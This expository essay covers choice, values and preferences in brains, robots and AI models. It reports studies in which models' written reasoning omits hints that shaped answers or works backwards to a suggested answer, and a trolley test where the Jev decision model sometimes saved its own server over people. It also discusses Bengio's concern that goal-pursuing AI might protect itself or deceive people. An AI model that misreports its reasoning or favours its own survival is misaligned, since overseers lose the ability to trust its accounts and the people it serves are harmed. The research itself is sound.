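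Levy and Glimcher (2012), in *The root of all value*, looked for the same thing in people. They combined 13 brain-scanning studies in which the rewards included money, food and attractive faces. Activity in one small area, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, rose with how much people wanted what they were offered. Levy and Glimcher acknowledge that showing a common currency also requires the activity to be equal when someone finds two different rewards equally desirable. Only two studies had tested this, one with money and faces and the other with money and food. Both found what the theory predicts, but every study in the review used money, which people are used to comparing with other things.

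### Choosing without values

Hayden and Niv (2021) argue in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that the brain may make many choices without computing economic values. They use "value" to mean one number for what an option is worth, on a scale that covers everything and doesn't depend on the alternatives. They accept that people can work out values when they need to, but doubt that people usually do.

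Someone choosing between an orange and a car doesn't need to give each one a number. If she is thirsty she takes the orange, and if she has to get somewhere she takes the car. Choosing between flats is harder, but she can still do it without adding up a total for each. She could start with the feature she cares about most, choose by it if the flats clearly differ, and go on to the next feature if they don't. In laboratory studies where people uncover information piece by piece, they tend to look at one feature across all the options before moving on to the next, which would be an odd way to work out a total for each option. Feature-by-feature rules can also produce preference cycles.

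The recordings are less clear than the juice example suggests. In a 1999 study, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv think most of the evidence fits this pattern better than the one in the three-juice study. If so, the neurons' activity reflects the result of a comparison, so the brain can't be using it as the input to that comparison. Most neurons in the region show no relation to value, and some fire less as value rises. If an experiment uses only three or four rewards, a neuron that responds to one particular reward, whatever its value, may by chance look as if it tracks value.

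Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons measure value on a single scale, two offers of 0.05 ml of juice together should produce the same response as one offer of 0.10 ml. They knew of no one who had run this test.

Their alternative is that people and animals learn directly what to do. Suppose four levers deliver 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A system that learns values would learn those four numbers. A system that only strengthens whatever actions turn out better than expected could end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It would always pull the third lever, which is as good a choice as any, but it would have no record that the fourth is equally good or that the second is better than the first.

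People sometimes behave as if they had learned which option to pick rather than what each option is worth. In a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, people learned which of two options won more often, and separately which of two others lost less often. When they later had to choose between the worse option from the winning pair and the better option from the losing pair, they tended to choose the one from the losing pair. That option was worth less, but it was the one they had learned to pick in its pair.

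In defense of values, *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) distinguishes a currency the brain uses when deciding from one it uses when learning. The lever-puller might need the second kind to register that three drops are better than two, even if it no longer uses values when it reaches for the lever. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* (Miller, Botvinick and colleagues, 2022) reached a similar conclusion about rats. But *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022) found that weak electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex in monkeys disrupted the comparison of values.

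Even if there is a common currency, it is a scale of value and doesn't itself make decisions. There may also be no single place where the brain uses it to decide. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* lists at least three other brain regions with signals of subjective value, and interfering with each of them also affects decisions.

Hayden and Niv also describe a choice with no central chooser. When a swarm of bees needs a new home, scouts inspect possible sites, which differ in about 20 ways that matter to bees. Each scout checks only three or four of these, and not very well. A scout that finds its site good enough returns and advertises it. The scouts then compete for supporters until one site wins, so the swarm can choose without any bee having to compare all the sites. Hayden and Niv cite evidence that deliberation in the brain works on similar principles.

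### Robots with several parts that decide

In a robot built in layers, like the one Brooks described, no part compares the options, and the same is true of a swarm. But a swarm's decision depends on how good the sites are, because its members advertise better sites more strongly. The layered robot's wiring settles in advance which layer takes priority, so it would turn aside for a cardboard box even if the door it was heading for were about to close for good. There is therefore some reason to say that the swarm as a whole chooses, and less reason to say that the robot does. The robot moves in only one direction at a time, but this doesn't show that it has a single decision-maker, since a car pushed by two people also moves in one direction.

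In newer robots, a planning model selects a step, such as packing a rain jacket, and an action model works out how to pick the jacket up. This doesn't necessarily mean that the robot contains two decision-makers. A person who decides to make a phone call doesn't also decide which muscles to contract, and we still count her as one decision-maker. The planning model is the better candidate for the robot's decision-maker because it is the only part that considers packing something else.

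The planner is easy to replace. When researchers talked the robot π0.7 through loading an air fryer, they did the planner's job themselves. A developer could connect the same planner to twenty robots, or install a different one overnight. If the planner is the chooser, then a program using the robot makes the choices, not the robot as a whole.

The division matters most when the two parts favour different things. An action model trained by reinforcement might, for example, favour shirts folded with the collar facing up. If a customer leaves a note asking for collars facing down, the planner might give the right instruction but the arm keep turning the collar up. The planner can repeat the instruction or stop the arm, but it can't change what the action model has learned.

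People have this problem too. Someone who has moved the kitchen bin may keep dropping teabags where it used to be. But she notices and minds, and after a week or so she drops them in the bin. Her intentions gradually change her habits, which is one reason to regard both as hers. In a robot like this one, the developer has to make that change.

### What a probe found in two language models

The planner in such a robot is typically a model that generates text, and it may contain more than one decision-maker. If language models play characters, each character might have its own mechanism for preferring things, or they might all share one. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for such a mechanism in two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B.

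The researchers started with 6,000 tasks, including maths problems, ordinary chatbot requests and harmful requests. The models repeatedly chose which of two tasks to complete, and the researchers used these choices to fit a utility to each task, as Mazeika and colleagues had done for outcomes. They then trained a linear probe to predict these utilities from a model's internal activity.

At each token, that activity is a list of thousands of numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. Say there were only three numbers, 2, 1 and 0.5, with weights of 0.5, −1 and 2 and a constant of 0.1. The predicted utility would be

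0.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.1

Training adjusts the linear probe's weights to bring its predictions as close as possible to the measured utilities. Because the probe can only compute a weighted sum of the model's activity, its success suggests that the information is already in the model in a simple form. The weights also define a direction in the space of possible activity. Gilg and colleagues call this direction the preference vector, and the probe predicts a higher utility for activity further along it.

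The probe's predictions for tasks it was not trained on correlated with the utilities at about 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. It did nearly as well on topics that were missing from its training. It read the activity at the end of a message containing a single task, before the model had written anything. The model's activity therefore contains information about how much it will favour a task even when there is nothing to compare the task with. Hayden and Niv thought that presenting one option at a time should be the best way to find values in the brain.

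If a model likes all stories and dislikes all fraud, a probe could still succeed just by recognising what a task is about. Gilg and colleagues wanted to know whether they had found an evaluative representation, which registers how good an option is for the system rather than what the option is like. A probe trained on another program's encoding of the same text did worse than theirs. They also changed the models' preferences but kept the tasks the same. After the instruction "you adore cheese", the probe gave tasks about cheese higher scores, and the changes in score had a correlation of about 0.95 with the changes in what the models chose.

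The probe also distinguished true statements from false ones, although nobody had trained it to. The direction may represent something broader than a preference between tasks, such as approval. Gilg and colleagues don't claim it is the only direction that tracks preferences.

To test whether the direction affects choices, the researchers added it to Gemma's activity on the words of one task and subtracted it on the words of the other. Gemma then picked the first task about 99% of the time, compared with about 1% when they swapped the signs. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The researchers chose how strongly to change the activity after seeing some of the results, so the exact percentages are exploratory, but an effect this large is unlikely to be an accident. The same method produced no comparable effect in Qwen.

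### The same direction under different characters

Gilg and colleagues then had Gemma play six characters: a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI called Aura that believes it is conscious, and a cruel man (the "evil" persona). The probe they had trained on the default assistant predicted all six characters' choices better than the assistant's own utilities did. A probe that had learned only the assistant's tastes should not have done so.

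The evil persona's utilities had a slight negative correlation with the assistant's (−0.15), but the probe's predictions had a positive correlation with the evil persona's utilities (0.24). This is better than expected but still weak, since the predictions account for only about 6% (0.24 squared) of the variation in what the evil persona preferred. Steering worked much better. Pushing Gemma's activity along the assistant's direction raised how often the characters chose a task from about 5% to about 95% on average.

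The researchers also took 500 harmful requests, paired each with a harmless one on the same topic, and gave every request an answer that did what the user asked. The harmless versions scored 4.52 higher on average when Gemma was playing the assistant, but the harmful versions scored 1.15 higher when it was playing the evil persona. The probe trained on the other program's encoding favoured the harmless versions in both roles. So the direction seems to track what is good from the point of view of the character Gemma is playing.

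This reversal was clear only in Gemma, and only at the end of the written answer. At the end of the user's message, and in Qwen, the gap between harmful and harmless shrank but did not reverse. The table shows how much of the evidence comes from one model.

| Test | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation with utilities, new tasks | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Correlation with utilities, new topics | 0.83 | 0.87 |
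| Steering the choice between two tasks | about 1% to 99% | no comparable effect |
| Harmful against harmless answers, evil persona | reverses | narrows |
| Assistant's probe on a model trained to be a sadist | not tested | −0.10 |

In the last row, the researchers had trained Qwen to be a sadist instead of asking it to play one, and the assistant's probe was useless for predicting its preferences. A similar probe did transfer to eleven characters trained into a small Llama model, so training a character doesn't always have this effect. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may have to fit its characters' preferences into a shared space, while a larger one can keep them separate.

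The researchers could steer the evil persona into picking helpful tasks by pushing along the direction, even though this went against the persona's instructions. That is hard to explain if the direction only measures how well a task fits the character's instructions, because pushing along it would then just make the model more obedient.

The researchers also looked for a single agent behind all the characters. If there were one, probes trained on different characters might all lean towards the same preferences, perhaps the assistant's. But when the researchers applied one character's probe to another character, its predictions were closer to the tastes of the character it was trained on than to the assistant's in 28 of 30 cases. After they accounted for both characters, what remained in the predictions was slightly closer to the mathematician's tastes than to the assistant's. They found no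 clear preference common to all the characters, though a linear probe trained on choices between tasks might miss one.

Gemma's characters therefore seem to share part of a mechanism for evaluating options, but they need not share preferences. If Gemma were the planner in a robot, a new prompt could give the robot different goals, and much the same mechanism would rank its options by those goals.

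### Whether the decision comes before the reasons

The probe could predict a good deal about what a model would choose before the model had written a word. Gilg and colleagues didn't study models that write out their reasoning first, but those models might also decide before the reasoning starts, and the reasoning might only justify the decision.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1. This shows that written reasoning can leave out what affected the answer, but not that the answer came before the reasoning. Another Anthropic study that year, by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, comes closer to showing this. When a user suggested an answer to a maths problem that was too hard for Claude 3.5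 Haiku, the model worked backwards from the suggestion to an intermediate step that would lead to it.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) tests whether a model decides before it reasons. Using probes of the model's internal activity, the researchers could often predict whether it would call a tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Prediction alone is weak evidence that the model had already decided, because an observer can predict that someone will take the brightest, quietest and cheapest flat even before that person has decided. But the researchers also changed some of the decisions by altering the early activity, and the model often went on to defend the new decision in its reasoning.

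Whether a model settles on its answer before or during its written reasoning seems to depend on the question. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that on easy questions of fact, a probe could read a model's final answer long before the written reasoning revealed it. On hard questions with several steps, the answer took shape as the model reasoned. Reasoning made GPT-5.4 Nano's answers much more consistent in the tests with ladders of better and worse options, so it must have changed many of them.

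Psychologists disagree about people in much the same way. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. The shoppers gave reasons such as the quality of the knit, and almost all of them denied that position had influenced them. Like the people who defended a photograph they had rejected, they seemed to be making up a plausible explanation. But these shoppers had no good reason to report, so the finding may not apply when people do have a good reason for their choice.

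Brain recordings suggest that it matters whether a choice has consequences. In 2008 Chun Siong Soon and colleagues predicted from brain scans which of two buttons people would press, several seconds before the people thought they had decided. The predictions were right only about 60% of the time, and the choice of button had no consequences. In 2019 Uri Maoz and colleagues had people choose between charities. In some trials the choice determined which charity would get a large donation, while in others both would get the same amount. A well-known build-up of brain activity appeared before the choices that didn't affect the donations, but was largely absent before those that did.

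Surgeons have treated some people's epilepsy by disconnecting their brain hemispheres. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient's left hemisphere a chicken's claw and his right hemisphere a snowy scene. His left hand, which the right hemisphere mostly controls, pointed to a picture of a shovel. When asked why he had picked the shovel, he said that you need one to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had no information about the snow.

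In split-brain patients, whose hemispheres have been surgically disconnected, one hemisphere can seem to explain a choice that the other made. Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two such patients in 2017 and found that both could report things that appeared on either side, in words or with either hand, although they couldn't compare one side with the other. The researchers concluded that the operation had divided what the patients saw without creating two people. Gazzaniga and others replied that one hemisphere may have been signalling to the other, for example with small movements.

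## Which machine tasks need the ability to choose

A sorting robot in a parcel depot reads a postcode, looks up the matching chute and drops the parcel in. It has to select actions, but the job doesn't require it to prefer any chute to another. Preferences might even get in the way if they were like those of many language models, which avoid tedious work when they can.

Other tasks are less specified, because the person assigning them may not have said everything she wants or may not have made up her mind.

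### When somebody supplies the score

A navigation program has a map with a travel time for each road, and its goal is to arrive in the fewest minutes. Suppose there are two ways from a depot to a customer:

- over the bridge: 12 + 9 = 21 minutes
- through the tunnel: 7 + 5 + 6 = 18 minutes

The program recommends the tunnel. If the tunnel has a £4 toll, the program also needs a rate for converting pounds into minutes. At one minute per pound, the toll brings the tunnel's total to 22 minutes, so the bridge is better. The driver can supply the rate, or tick a box marked "no tolls" so that none is needed.

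Chess adds an opponent. Suppose a program is considering two moves, and the opponent has two replies to each. The program scores the four resulting positions from its own side and assumes that the opponent will pick the reply that hurts it most:

- take the knight: +3 or −5, so at worst −5
- retreat the bishop: +1 or 0, so at worst 0

A chess program might retreat its bishop because that move scores higher than the alternatives. Some programs learn how to score moves by playing against themselves, but the rules of chess define winning, and the developers decided to reward it.

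In both cases, a system can complete the task by ranking the options by the supplied score. McCarthy would say that the chess program has a little free will, and he may be right. But the program earns no extra tournament points for having free will or for preferring a beautiful sacrifice to a dull win.

### Robots that have to find their own power

David McFarland, who studied animal behaviour, and Tom Bösser considered a harder case in *Intelligent Behavior in Animals and Robots* (1993). A self-sufficient robot must do useful work and keep itself supplied with energy. Working uses up energy, and the robot can't work while it refuels. McFarland and Bösser argued that it therefore has to weigh two different kinds of benefit against each other, as an animal does when it leaves shelter to find food.

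In the 1990s Luc Steels's laboratory in Brussels, with McFarland's help, built an arena where small robots faced this problem. Lamps in boxes drew on the same electricity supply as the robots' charging station. To keep enough power for itself, a robot had to leave the station and dim the lamps by pushing against their boxes.

A trade-off of this kind is more complicated than the one the cleaning robot faced, because the value of each good depends on the robot's condition. Suppose a weeding robot has a backlog of 6 units of work and is 4 units short of fuel. Its engineer has made the penalty for each shortfall equal to its square, so large shortfalls are disproportionately bad. An hour of weeding or charging removes one unit from the matching shortfall. (The sums leave out the fuel that the next hour will use.)

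- weed: 6² − 5² = 11 points saved
- charge: 4² − 3² = 7 points saved

So it weeds. Two hours later the backlog is 4 and the fuel shortage is 6, and the figures have changed places:

- weed: 4² − 3² = 7 points saved
- charge: 6² − 5² = 11 points saved

The robot now charges, although nobody has changed its settings. The engineer chose to square both shortfalls and give them the same weight, so the robot needs only a common scale. It doesn't need preferences of its own in any stronger sense, even if someone watching might say that it had become hungry.

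McFarland and Bösser thought the market would shape robots roughly as natural selection shapes animals, because customers would stop buying designs that made bad trade-offs. Years of sales might then shape how a robot weighs its options more than any engineer's judgment does. The robot could still have preferences, since animals didn't choose their drives either, but a customer who wants a field weeded doesn't need to know whether it has them.

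The common scale doesn't help when the robot meets something that nobody put on it. Suppose the weeding robot finds a lark's nest in the row. Its penalties cover only weeds and fuel, and the farmer has never mentioned birds. The robot could stop and ask her, or try to predict what she would say. Either way, it would be trying to learn her preference.

### Instructions that leave the matter open

People who delegate work often leave gaps in their instructions. Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to book a hotel and tells it that she prefers a sea view to a city view, and breakfast to no breakfast. One hotel has a sea view but no breakfast, and the other has breakfast but a city view. Her instructions don't determine which to book, and a good agent would first have to notice this.

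In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Hosseini, Khanna and Wang tested whether models notice when stated preferences leave a question open. They gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open model with 120 billion parameters lists of preferences, then asked some questions that the preferences settled and some that they didn't. For example, someone who prefers Rome to Paris and Paris to Oslo must prefer Rome to Oslo if her preferences are transitive. But if she has said only that she prefers Rome to both Paris and Oslo, we can't infer how she ranks those two.

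The models did much worse on the open questions, and in several settings they almost never recognised that there was no answer. They did best when an item was missing from a list, and worst when nothing was missing and they had to work out that the listed preferences didn't settle the comparison.

The models' error appears when they compare bundles. Suppose a user has ranked four books, and the model must say whether she would prefer her first and fourth choices or her second and third. The ranking alone doesn't answer this, because the first bundle has both the best book and the worst. On almost every question like this, all four models favoured the bundle with the highest-ranked item. They did so even when that bundle had one item and the other had 20, though most people would probably take the 20.

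Few of the models' answers stated the assumption behind them. When Hosseini and colleagues gave credit to those that did, the gap between open and settled questions hardly changed. Letting the models write and run code removed the errors caused by long lists, but their answers to the open bundle questions were always wrong because they had written the same assumption into the program.

A multiple-choice format with the option "there is not enough information to decide" helped on some tasks. It made Gemini better at recognising gaps in partly ordered lists, but it led Claude to pick that option even when the preferences settled the question. GPT-5.2 and the open model made a related mistake without any prompting. They often stopped searching too early and treated two items as impossible to compare when a chain of stated preferences connected them.

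The study used written questions and the models took no actions, so it doesn't show how often an agent would book the wrong hotel. All four models are also older than the best ones of late 2026. OpenAI claims on its *GPT-6 Astra* launch page that this newer model fills in routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the outcome. That is the right behaviour for booking the hotel, if the model can tell which gaps are routine.

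The models already settled questions too readily, using a rule the user had never given them, so their failures don't suggest that they needed stronger preferences. An agent could do this work well with no taste in hotels if it recognised when the user's preferences didn't settle the choice. It could then ask her or, if the stakes were low, just pick a hotel, as a shopper picks a can of soup.

### Options on a par

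Asking the user only helps if she has an answer. Sometimes she has thought carefully, knows everything relevant, and still finds neither option better. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks many important choices are like this. She argues that the options in such cases may be "on a par" rather than equally good.

Her evidence is the small-improvement test. Take someone who could become a lawyer or a clarinettist:

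1. After long thought, neither career seems better to her overall.
2. Someone offers to raise the lawyer's salary by £500 a year. Law with the raise is clearly better than law without it.
3. Law with the raise still doesn't seem better than music.

Suppose the two careers were equal, each with a utility of, say, 70. A raise that adds 0.1 would bring law to 70.1 and make it better than music. Law with the raise isn't better than music, so the two careers were not equal, and by the first step neither was better.

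Chang argues that the two careers can be compared. Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, retell her argument with artists. It is hard to say whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, but Michelangelo was plainly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and dreadful composer. A sculptor can therefore be compared with a composer. By the same reasoning, law is better than a career as a clarinettist whom nobody will pay to hear. Chang concludes that "on a par" is a fourth relation, alongside better, worse and equal. When two options are on a par, a small improvement to one doesn't make it better than the other, but a large one would.

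The philosopher John Broome thinks that such cases are vague. In a series of churches ordered from very impressive to not impressive at all, some are clearly more impressive than Stonehenge and some clearly less, but for some in between it is indeterminate whether they are more impressive. Others might say that one career is better and the person doesn't know which. If her judgements are correct, the test shows that the careers are not equal, but it doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

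In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang thinks the explanation determines whether a machine may toss a coin. If the options are vague, uncertain or impossible to compare, she sees nothing in how they relate that forbids tossing one. If they are on a par, she thinks it is never permissible to toss a coin for that reason. Someone might still toss one for another reason, such as saving time.

This seems too strict for small choices. If two delivery routes are on a par, one quicker and the other quieter, it is hard to see what the robot would do wrong by tossing a coin. It would be careless for a career app to enrol a user in law school on a coin toss, but we can explain that without parity, because it is her life and she would want to make the decision herself even if the careers were exactly equal.

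### Whether parity limits machines

In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman argues that hard choices, where the options are on a par (neither is better, but they are not equal), set a theoretical limit on what AI can decide. Machine learning requires a utility function, also called a reward or objective function, which assigns each option a number. Of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so a utility function cannot represent options on a par. Goodman adds that only human agency can resolve hard choices in the design of AI, citing the debate over which definition of fairness an algorithm should follow.

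He is right that no single number per option can represent the lawyer's case. But a program can use several sets of numbers. Suppose it scores each career for income and enjoyment, and the user can say only that income should count for 40% to 60% of the total. The program ranks one career above another only if it scores higher under every weighting in that range.

| Career | Income | Enjoyment | Total if income counts 40% | Total if income counts 60% |
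| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Music | 4 | 8 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Law | 8 | 4 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Law with a small raise | 8.5 | 4 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| Law with a huge raise | 11 | 4 | 6.8 | 8.2 |

Music wins at one end of the range of weightings and law at the other, so neither is better. The small raise improves law on every weighting, but music still wins at 40%. With the huge raise, law wins on every weighting. The program's verdicts match the person's in the small-improvement test. Chang would probably say that the program represents indeterminate weights and not real parity, and she allows that some existing designs make room for indeterminacy. But the program finds the cases that a person might want to settle herself.

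Goodman also infers too much about what a system can say from how it learns. Developers do need an objective to train a language model, but that objective scores the model's answers, not the careers a user is choosing between. Developers could reward the answer "neither is better, so it's up to you" whenever good human judges agreed with it.

Laitinen and Sahlgren expect this to be difficult because parity isn't transitive. For example, law can be on a par with music, and music with law plus a small raise, even though law with the raise is better than law without it. They conclude that the training data would need labels on pairs of items, not just on each item. For 100 job candidates, that means 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. Fewer labels may sometimes be enough, since the table shows the same pattern using only two scores per career. But somebody still has to supply the scores and the range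 of weights, and those may be hard to get.

They also worry that value often doesn't follow the measurable facts in a simple way. A tenth car adds much less to its owner's life than the first did. A machine missing one part may be worthless as a machine, even if every other part works perfectly. A robot that misjudged value in such cases would fail to recognise many hard choices, however well it represented parity.

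Even if a robot recognises a hard choice, Laitinen and Sahlgren deny that it could resolve it by making the kind of commitment Chang describes, because robots lack the authority over their own lives that people exercise when they make promises. A designer cannot make the commitment for the robot either. If she programs it always to rank option P above option R, it no longer faces a hard choice between those two, but it may still face one between P and a slightly better version of R.

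A delivery robot could stop and phone its user to ask which option to take, although Laitinen and Sahlgren point out that we could then hardly call it fully autonomous. They also think it worth considering whether the robot could treat both options as good enough and flip a coin.

Chang's own proposal is similar to the phone call. She wants designers to build machines that recognise hard choices, so that people can take part in those decisions. Many existing systems already involve a person, for example to approve or abort a machine's decision. Under her proposal, a person would be involved because the options are on a par, even if the machine were certain of all the facts.

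This seems a good reply to Goodman. If a machine can sort 95 job applications and return the five that need a human decision, an employer can accept that limit. Returning decisions to a person works less well when there is no time to ask, as in a car about to crash, or when the person approves whatever the machine ranks first. The machine must also recognize which five need a human decision, and the models in the August study might well have failed to do that.

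### Models that answer without writing

In autumn 2026 several companies released products, which they call decision models, that hand over some of their cases in this way. The best known is TypeSafe's Jev, which the company's founder, Diogo Almeida, announced on 14 September in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026). A developer sends Jev a description of a situation, some questions, and the possible answers to each. Jev returns a probability for every answer and writes no text. Almeida recommends it for what he calls "smart if-statements", such as sorting requests or checking the output of other models.

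OpenAI soon released a similar service. According to TuttoTech's *OpenAI lancia Decisions API* (2026), developers can ask it for the probability that something is true, such as that a photograph shows a damaged product, for a choice from a list, or for a position on a scale. When choosing which department should handle a customer's complaint about being charged twice, the model might give billing a probability of 0.95. The developer's program can then forward the message automatically if the probability is above some threshold, and otherwise send it to a person. OpenAI recommends including an option such as "other" for messages that fit none of the departments.

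If the probabilities are accurate, a developer can estimate how many errors a threshold will allow. Of 1,000 messages that the model sorts with 95% confidence, the developer can expect about 50 to go to the wrong department. A firm can let the program act if it accepts that many errors, or raise the threshold and employ more staff to sort the rest.

Despite their name, these models do very little of what people do when they choose, and Weizenbaum would have called what they do deciding rather than choosing. The developer lists the options and sets the threshold. Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* notes that the developer, not Jev, is responsible for deciding how to use the confidence figures. Jev also keeps no memory between requests, so its decision in one case can't commit it to anything in the next.

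For much office work, that is enough. Snowflake, which sells its own decision model, says such models are for large numbers of simple tasks that need no complex reasoning. In *Decisions Are All You Need*, also for Snowflake, Reini tested a very small decision model, which correctly answered all 48 easy questions, 64 of 72 standard ones, and 63 of 111 hard ones (about 57%). Larger models should do better, but the test shows how quickly performance can fall as questions get harder.

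Almeida claims that Jev "can't hallucinate" because it can only give answers from the developer's list, but it can still give the wrong one. In Help Net Security's *Cloudflare bets you're overpaying an LLM to read your invoices* (2026), Cloudflare is more careful about a related model, saying that every answer is "well formed, not necessarily correct".

A probability of 0.95 for "billing" means that billing is very likely the right department. In a hard choice, such as one between law and music when the two are on a par, neither option is the right answer, and it isn't clear what a probability of 0.6 for law would mean. A probability near 0.5 might mean that the options are on a par and the user has to make up her mind, or only that the model has too little information and somebody should find out more.

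In *Jev Meets the Trolley Problem*, Landes (2026) gave decision models questions that nobody would normally leave to software. In one, a runaway trolley would kill five people unless the model diverted it onto a track where it would destroy the model's own server. With one wording, Jev scored diverting the trolley at 0.69, 0.67 and 0.72 in three runs. With a shorter prompt that described the options in a different order, the scores were 0.40, 0.41 and 0.36. When there were 20 people on the track, Jev saved its server instead of the people in 16 of 48 versions of the prompt. OpenAI's model never did, and one small model did in 47 of the 48.

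The wording affected the scores too much to infer from them that Jev wants to survive. A program that required 85% confidence before acting would have called a person both times. But a program that took the higher-scoring answer would have saved the five people with one prompt and the server with the other, and its developer might never have noticed that the wording determined the choice.

### Building systems without goals of their own

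Some researchers want to keep much more capable AI systems to this limited role. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued that developers should stop racing to build AI that pursues goals in the world, because such AI might start protecting itself or deceiving people to reach those goals. They proposed instead a "Scientist AI" that would explain what it observes and answer questions about it, without having goals for what happens next. One part would develop theories of how the world works, and another would use them to estimate the probability that a statement is true.

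It could also check the actions of other systems. Suppose an agent wants to release a software update, and the Scientist AI has two theories about what the update will do. It gives the first a probability of 70%, and the second 30%. On the first theory the chance of serious harm is 1%, and on the second it is 40%:

0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.127, or about 13%

If people have set the limit at 5%, the Scientist AI blocks the update. A system that relied only on the theory it rated most likely would have estimated the risk at 1% and allowed the update. The Scientist AI can block the update without having a preference about it, but people have to define harm and set the limit.

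The main objection is that open-ended work requires an agent. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that systems that act will outperform systems that only answer, even at finding things out, because they can learn which data to collect and which calculations are worth making. Someone looking for a new drug has to decide which experiments to run and drop a question when it turns out to be the wrong one. Nobody can specify in advance how to score all these decisions. Companies would also rather buy a system that does the work than one that answers questions about it, so even if a Scientist AI were safer, it might not sell.

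The objection is convincing about one kind of goal. A system that works on a drug for six months has to set intermediate goals, such as getting a cleaner sample, and be able to give them up. But it can derive these from the goal its employer supplied, much as a chess program pursues an open file because that helps it win. It doesn't follow that the system needs final goals of its own, or that it must care about the drug.

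The boundary is not very secure, however. A user could ask a Scientist AI which step would be most likely to lead to the drug, carry out that step, report the result and ask again. She might then write a short program to do the asking for her. The model would still only be answering questions, but the model and the program together would be pursuing her goal.

Keeping the goal hers is harder when the work raises a question she never considered. The system may find a second compound that works less well but would cost a tenth as much to make. She might prefer a cheap drug for many people to a better one for a few, or the two might be on a par. A system that only optimised the score she gave it in January would never mention the second compound, and one that wanted cheap drugs for its own reasons might switch to it without telling her. She needs a system that recognises the choice and brings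 it to her.
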